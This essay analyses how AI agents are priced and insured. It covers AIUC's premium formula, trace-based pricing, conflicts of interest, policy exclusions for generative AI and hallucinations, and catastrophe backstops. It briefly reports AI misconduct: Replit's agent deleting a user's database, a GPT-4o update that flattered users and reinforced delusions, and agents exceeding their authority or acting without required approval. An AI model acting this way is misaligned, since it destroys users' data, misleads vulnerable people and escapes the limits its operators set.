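If the vendor halves the failure rate, the premium halves to $37,500. The vendor then knows what a safety improvement is worth to this customer, which is much of the appeal of Kvist's idea. The 20 percent discount for good safeguards is realistic, since cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent.

The formula has no separate term for expenses, though an insurer has to pay brokers, claims staff and testers. If these took another 25 percent of the premium, the insurer would divide the $60,000 by 0.55 instead of 0.8, and the premium would be about $109,000. Some expenses stay the same however safe the agent becomes, so a real premium would fall by less than half when the failure rate halves.

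The factors can also count the same thing twice. The performance evaluation tests the agent with its safeguards switched on, so the failure rate already reflects them. A further discount makes sense only for things the test can't measure, such as a good plan for shutting the agent down. Similarly, if the $4,000 comes from claims against banks, it already includes part of what makes banks expensive to insure.

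The accumulation loading is the least certain input. Trout and colleagues believe that accumulation risk is low for now, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly. An insurer that chose a loading of 2 instead of 1.25 would charge $120,000 for the same agent, and testing the agent could not show which loading was right.

### Where the price can go wrong

The example assumes one claim per 100,000 conversations, but a test counts errors, and most errors don't lead to claims. That claim rate could come from an agent that gives a wrong answer in one conversation out of 1,000, if one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim. AIUC can measure the error rate before anyone buys a policy. Only experience with real customers can show how many errors lead to claims, and if the true figure is one in 50, the expected loss doubles. Trout and colleagues say that early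 audits will teach insurers which tests are most predictive, which implies that insurers don't know yet.

Agents also change during the policy year. The vendor may rewrite the agent's instructions, give it a new tool or switch to another foundation model. The bank may extend the service from one country to five. AIUC lists changes like these as reasons to reassess an agent. Quarterly tests will catch some of their effects, but a harmful update the day after a test could go unnoticed for three months. Trout and colleagues would like model providers to share data on how policyholders use their agents, much as some car insurers track driving. The insurer could then base the premium on the number of conversations, and would learn of a new model or tool without waiting for the next audit.

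The third problem is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy insurance when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. Two banks might have agents that look similar, but one has expected losses of $20,000 and the other $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $60,000, before expenses and profit. The careful bank declines, so the insurer covers only the careless one and loses money until it raises the price to $100,000.

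Testing is the obvious remedy, and AIUC's approach looks much better than a questionnaire, which applicants may fill in wrongly by mistake or on purpose. But Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent," so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. A vendor could certify its most cautious version and sell the bank another. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which version the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

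### Pricing from an agent's logs

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose setting prices from traces, the logs of what an agent does during a task. They price each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same action, such as deleting a file, can be harmless in one customer's test environment and ruinous in a bank's live systems.

Their method first sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action on five things: whether anyone can reverse it, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an agent that only reads files has no claimable losses. Finally, fixed rules turn the scores into an expected payout:

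**Expected payout = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]**

Here p is the probability of a claim, v discounts for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the part the customer pays first), and C is the policy's limit. E means the average over possible losses. In an invented example, there is a 2 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000, the limit is $25,000, v is 0.9 and ρ is zero. The insurer would pay the full $25,000 limit, so the expected payout is 0.02 × 0.9 × $25,000, or $450.

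Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks. The average pricing error was about $17,700 per task when every user of a product was charged the same price, and $569 when prices were based on traces. The single price also caused adverse selection. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and left, and the premium rose toward the cost of the riskiest financial users.

The $569 is much less impressive than it looks because Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims and used their own rules to generate the losses that the prices had to match. Experts reviewed 300 of the rules' outputs and accepted 295, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The researchers' risk score got 0.637 at ranking 5,000 coding runs by danger, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They present their results as evidence about which pricing policies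 work better, not as rates that an insurer could charge.

Another part of the study used 1,000 logs from real coding agents. The researchers stopped or reviewed an agent's work when the expected savings exceeded the cost of stepping in. This cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, though the dollar values again came from the researchers' rules. Better pricing alone did not reduce these losses, because a premium only changes who pays. It also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. To stay solvent, the insurer had to add a large charge for extreme losses, and then fewer customers bought the insurance.

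AIUC's approach can give the bank a price before the agent starts work, while trace pricing needs a history of similar tasks. Once the agent is working, its logs should be a better guide to its risk than simulated complaints. The two methods complement each other, and the usage data that Trout and colleagues want from model providers includes traces. Xu and colleagues stress that pricing works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because otherwise past tasks are no guide to future ones. That includes a complaints agent but not a general assistant that can do anything an employee asks.

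### Do insurers tell the truth?

Kvist trusts insurers to judge these risks because they lose money when they are wrong. His best precedent is nuclear power. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers with little data estimated roughly one serious reactor incident per 400 years of operation, which a later study found to be about right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

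Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a soft market, when insurers compete hard for customers, an underwriter who insists on better security may lose the sale to one who doesn't. Trout and colleagues think that earlier minimum requirements, such as a second login step in addition to a password, could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums sharply in 2020 and 2021. They expect the same problem with AI agents, and they accuse reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, of letting insurers compete by lowering their standards. Kvist co-wrote their report, which gives a good reason to doubt his claim.

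Among large cyber insurers, the gap between the best and worst quartiles in claims as a percentage of premiums was 53 points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Careful underwriting therefore seems to pay, as Kvist would predict, but the worst insurers had already sold their policies at the wrong price.

Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee good information. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and good underwriters may have picked the better-run companies, but Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap.

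In his phrase, Kvist also conflates finding out the truth with telling it. An insurer profits from knowing more than its rivals, so it has a reason to keep its claims data to itself. Trout and colleagues complain that insurers often decline to pool such data even where competition law allows it. The bank learns its own premium, which is useful, but not how often agents like its own fail.

### The examiner that also arranges the insurance

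AIUC's incentives are more complicated than an ordinary insurer's because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which gave their paying customers inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

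Some details of the process support the criticism. AIUC helps vendors prepare for tests that it then runs itself. Under five of the standard's requirements, vendors must appoint "expert third parties" for tests at least every three months. AIUC does this recurring testing under the current certification model. It is independent of the vendor, but it earns money when more vendors seek certificates.

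AIUC has real safeguards. Outside firms audit the vendor's policies and controls. One is BSI, the British standards body, which offers the audit as the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors. AIUC publishes the standard and a record of its changes, so critics can check whether it has weakened a requirement. It also disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence." But the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

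The founders' main reply, as Zeltser reports it, is that AIUC would bear losses directly when certified agents fail. That would be a real improvement on rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when bonds they had rated highly went bad. But other insurers back the policies, so the strength of the reply depends on AIUC's own share of the losses. The reply also doesn't apply to vendors that buy a certificate without a policy, because AIUC would have no claim to pay if their agents failed, though it might lose some of its reputation.

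## What insurers cover and what they exclude

The bank now has a price for insuring its complaints agent, but what the insurance covers depends on the policy's wording. Most companies that use AI agents have only older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies, while a handful of firms sell new ones that explicitly cover AI losses and charge for that cover.

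### Silent coverage

As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, according to an Aon fact sheet that Trout and colleagues cite. Aon is a broker with an interest in selling new policies, and three of its employees co-wrote the report. The figure also looks too precise. Trout and colleagues quote a complaint that insurers' managers don't know their exposure to AI because they haven't asked about it and have no data, and without a known total, the share in silent coverage is hard to calculate. Still, the true share is probably high, because so few companies have bought explicit AI coverage.

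Most of this exposure falls under four kinds of policy: cyber, general liability, directors' and officers' liability, and technology errors and omissions, which pays when a technology product or service fails a client. One mistake by an agent can involve several. Suppose the complaints agent emails one customer's account details to another and promises both customers refunds that the bank doesn't owe. The cyber insurer may call the refunds a professional error, and the professional liability insurer may call the email a data breach. Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, expects such disputes over which policy should pay to be more common than outright gaps in coverage.

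In 2024, criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives at the engineering firm Arup and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million, about $25 million. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a claim like this could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering coverage, and that the parties would probably dispute whether the transfer was voluntary. No AI agent was at fault in Arup's case, but if an agent fell for the same trick, the insurer could also argue that the criminals had not deceived a person.

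Insurers faced this problem before with "silent cyber," when property and other policies neither included nor excluded computer attacks and the parties litigated the wording for years. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that AI is changing faster than insurers can rewrite their policies.

### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording for American insurers. Its new forms, effective in January 2026, let an insurer exclude generative AI from a general liability policy. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, a category that usually includes defamation. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, so the definition covers both chatbots and agents that move money.

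Insurers don't have to use the forms, and some have written their own. Trout and colleagues give W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance as examples. Ross (2026), citing the Financial Times, names American International Group and Great American among the insurers that have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

US regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms, according to an April 2026 article in The Information that Trout and colleagues cite. Approval lets an insurer choose which customers' policies will carry an exclusion, so the figure doesn't show how many companies have lost coverage.

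The ISO forms matter less to the bank than the headlines suggest, because general liability insurance mainly pays for injuries and damage, while a complaints agent's mistakes mostly cost people money. A change in professional liability insurance matters more to the bank. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in that market were moving from policies that don't mention AI toward either explicit coverage or absolute exclusions. The law firm Fenwick describes exclusions as the more common choice across the insurance market.

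Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand," as companies pay to get back the coverage they lost. Munich Re sells the replacement, which helps explain the suspicion that warnings about AI liability are a sales campaign. But the old coverage was free only because insurers hadn't noticed they were providing it, and it was unlikely to stay free after the first large claims.

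### The new policies

| Seller | Launch | Buyer | Losses covered | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | Businesses | Failures of AI systems | Munich Re |
| Armilla | April 2025 | North American businesses that use AI | Legal costs and damages when customers sue or regulators investigate | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| AIUC | February 2026 | ElevenLabs | Financial loss from hallucinations, data leaks, unauthorized advice | Traditional insurers, unnamed |
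| Testudo | Early 2026 | Companies that use generative AI | Liability when the AI causes harm | Backing from Lloyd's |

Armilla, a startup in Toronto, began with a limit of $15 million. The highest limit on any standalone AI policy is now $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB entered the market in March 2026. Other insurers, such as Coalition and AXA XL, instead add AI clauses to their cyber policies, often with lower limits than the rest of the policy.

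The title of TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, is wrong. Munich Re had sold AI insurance for almost eight years by then, and Armilla for ten months. The summary itself claims only that this was the first policy for an AI agent. That is harder to refute, but it depends on how agents are distinguished from chatbots, and Armilla's product already covered generative AI tools. ElevenLabs calls the policy "first-of-its-kind" and announced that its voice agents could now be insured for the first time. It also claims to be the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, which is a safer claim because AIUC created AIUC-1.

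Armilla's underwriting also resembles AIUC's. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom* that Armilla tests a client's AI for security holes, bias and regulatory compliance before insuring it. Testudo, by contrast, can quote a price within an hour, based on the client's model provider, use of AI and business. AIUC has a better claim to originality for its standard, AIUC-1, than for its insurance policy. In July 2025 Kvist told Fortune (2025) that other startups were working on AI insurance but none was building a similar standard.

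The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, so it is useful to deployers as well as to the vendor, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. A vendor chooses its three to five most serious risks and buys coverage for those, so two companies with AIUC policies may have quite different protection.

TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers currently hold the risk, which weakens the founders' argument that AIUC has its own money at stake. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money during an early research phase, but those losses would not come from paying claims.

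Insurers have kept launching products since the summer. In September, CFC followed Beazley and added AI coverage to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In October, a San Francisco startup called Harbor raised $10 million. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If it does, Harbor will have a financial stake in its own judgment, as AIUC's founders say they do.

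Cowbell's policy, on sale from January 1, 2027, is the most detailed of the new products. It is for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, and it pays after an "AI Incident," which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The buyer's own covered losses may include money sent to the wrong place and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy also addresses the cost of restoring operations. Jason Lemkin would have needed such cover if he had been unable to recover the database that Replit's agent deleted.

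Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Non-admitted insurers have more freedom over wording and price, but if one fails, state guaranty funds generally don't protect its customers.

### The hallucination problem

AIUC arranges insurance against hallucinations. Yet in a report, Cristian Trout and colleagues, including Kvist, write that "the most workable approach today" is for insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying foundation model, and they list hallucinations among those failures. Kvist may disagree, since only Trout, the lead author, is committed to every claim in the report, but Trout works for AIUC too.

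The reason for the advice is accumulation risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80 percent of the market for the foundation models that companies build on. Suppose an insurer sells the $20,000 policy with a $1 million limit to 1,000 companies, and in a normal year 1 percent of them have a failure that costs the full limit. The insurer collects $20 million and pays out $10 million. If 400 of the companies run their agents on the same model, and a bad update makes all of those agents fail in one week, the insurer owes $400 million, or twenty years of premiums.

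Nothing like this has happened yet, but model makers do send changes to all their users at once. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and withdrew the update a week later, after users found that the model was reinforcing people's delusions. Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup protects well against an outage, because the developer knows it has to switch, but it doesn't help much when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers that sound confident.

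Excluding foundation models would not remove the whole problem, either. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing that agents run on. A flaw in a popular tool could affect every company that uses it, and agents from different companies could react to each other in a chain, as trading algorithms have in flash crashes. A single appeals court ruling could also make thousands of deployers liable for mistakes that used to cost them nothing.

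The exclusion is hard to apply. If the complaints agent tells a customer that the bank refunds fees within 90 days when the limit is 30, the claims adjuster has to find out why. The model may have invented the number, the bank's search system may have fetched an old document, or the vendor's instructions may have pushed the agent to please customers. The adjuster can give the same question to the model without the vendor's software, but a generative model may answer correctly the second time, and by then its maker may have retired that version. Trout and colleagues admit that without detailed logs the exclusion is "effectively unenforceable," and few claims will be large enough to justify the investigation.

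A hallucination that reaches a customer may not have a single cause, because the foundation model usually produces the false statement and the vendor's safeguards then fail to catch it. A broadly worded exclusion for losses "arising from" the model could therefore remove nearly every hallucination from a policy sold as covering them. TBPN Digest describes the ElevenLabs policy as covering "application-layer risks," which could mean that it pays when the vendor's own software causes the hallucination but not when the model does. The answer depends on the policy's wording, which a buyer should read before paying.

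A buyer whose policy has the broad exclusion may recover very little. The insurer would refuse the claim because the model failed, and the model maker's contract would usually cap its liability at about a year's fees. American courts generally require an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so uncertainty about the cause may help the buyer, but winning a lawsuit two years later wouldn't give the buyer the confidence that Kvist wants to sell.

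A narrower exclusion, limited to failures that affect many of a provider's customers at once, would solve most of this. The insurer could then pay for isolated hallucinations as ordinary losses. Trout and colleagues mention that some current policies exclude large-scale outages in this way. To apply such an exclusion, the adjuster would need to know only how many other companies had the same problem that week, which is much easier to establish than why a model produced one number rather than another.

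### Would anyone have insured Air Canada?

No policy would have paid the C$812 awarded to Jake Moffatt, because an airline's deductible would be far higher. A larger loss is a more useful test. If Air Canada's chatbot had given the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers, and each had won C$651 in damages as Moffatt did, the airline would owe about C$6.5 million.

An ordinary general liability policy probably wouldn't cover the claim, with or without the ISO exclusion, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. A professional liability policy that didn't mention AI might cover it. Hemmadi writes that AI insurance such as Armilla's could "in theory" have covered the airline's costs, and Armilla set out to insure against customers' claims over malfunctioning AI tools.

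Testudo's policy would depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never disclosed. If the chatbot repeated an outdated line from a script the airline had written, it wasn't generative AI and the policy wouldn't apply. The same question applies to AIUC's coverage, which might also exclude a true hallucination as a model failure. Under Cowbell's policy, which is sold to much smaller companies, the wrong answer would count as an AI Incident, and the policy could pay to correct it and notify the passengers. Cowbell's announced list of covered customer claims includes discrimination, infringement, bodily injury and property damage. It doesn't include a passenger's purely financial loss, although Cowbell describes the list as incomplete.

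Even a policy that clearly covered the mistake might pay nothing. Suppose it has a deductible of C$1,000 per claim. If the passengers' cases count as 10,000 separate claims, each is below the deductible and the insurer owes nothing. If they count as one loss, because one error caused them all, the insurer owes almost the whole C$6.5 million, up to the policy's limit. Aggregation clauses decide which applies, but they are notoriously hard to interpret. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify which shared causes, such as a single bad dataset, make losses count as one.

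### Losses too large for private insurers

Kvist accepts that some AI disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. His model for these is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that divided the cost of nuclear accidents between private insurers and the government. He wants lawmakers to set in advance where private liability ends and public liability begins, and thinks this could speed up adoption, according to TBPN Digest.

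Today the nuclear scheme has three layers, according to Trout and colleagues. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, which would be about $6.5 billion for a $20 billion accident. The scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

The middle layer of the nuclear system would be difficult to copy for AI. The operators of dozens of reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only three companies dominate the market for foundation models. If they split $13 billion equally, each would owe more than $4 billion, possibly for a rival's mistake. One attraction of sharing the cost is that the companies would have a strong reason to inspect each other. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer, like the mutual that nuclear operators use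 to enforce safety standards among themselves.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some coverage for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. Insurers lost more than $40 billion from the September 11 attacks and rushed to exclude terrorism. Airlines and builders that needed coverage to operate had to stop until governments stepped in. A government guarantee for AI losses above about $50 billion could prevent a repeat. But a company may take fewer precautions if taxpayers will pay for the worst outcome. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this in the federal terrorism insurance program that began after the attacks, and want the government to demand security and transparency in return for its guarantee.

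Kvist also expects catastrophe bonds to cover AI disasters. Investors might put $100 million into a trust and receive interest well above the market rate. If a defined AI disaster happened, the trust would use their money to pay claims. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond matured. Such bonds draw on a much larger pool of capital than the insurance industry has, but they supply only about 0.5 percent of coverage in the cyber market, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Another problem for AI bonds is that the companies building the models know far more about the danger than investors would.

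### Limits, forecasts and claims

Trout and colleagues believe that large companies could have billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and wording. They estimate that the largest users of agents will need ten to a hundred times today's limits. A company usually buys this much insurance as a tower, in which each insurer takes one layer of the loss. At $50 million a layer, $1 billion would take twenty policies. Insurers will hesitate to write that many while most of their customers depend on the same three model providers.

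Kvist expects the whole market to reach $500 billion by 2030. Cyber insurance took about three decades to reach roughly $15 billion a year in premiums worldwide. Deloitte estimated premiums for AI insurance at $80 million in 2025 and forecast $4.77 billion by 2032, Hemmadi reported. Steady growth between those two figures, at almost 80 percent a year, would bring premiums to about $1.5 billion in 2030. Kvist's forecast is more than 300 times as large.

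Premiums of $500 billion also look implausible next to the most optimistic forecasts for agents. McKinsey expects agents to handle $5 trillion of commerce in 2030, so the premiums would equal ten cents for every dollar of it. Gartner forecasts $15 trillion in business purchases through agents by 2028, which would lower that to about three cents, still a lot to pay for insurance on a purchase order. Aon, which would profit from a boom, expects companies to adopt AI insurance more slowly than they adopted coverage for earlier digital risks, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

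Little claims experience supports any of these forecasts. No paid claim under the new policies is publicly known, and none of the sellers appears to have published a loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. The best evidence comes from insurers' older business. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports too few clearly confirmed AI losses to rank AI among the main causes of claims today. But in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

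Both can be true, because "linked to AI" may include a deepfake fraud like Arup's, and Allianz believes AI contributes to many losses in ways nobody can prove. US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before, according to Trout and colleagues. Most of those cases will take years to lead to a payment, so an insurer that sets its prices in 2026 may not find out until the end of the decade whether they were high enough.
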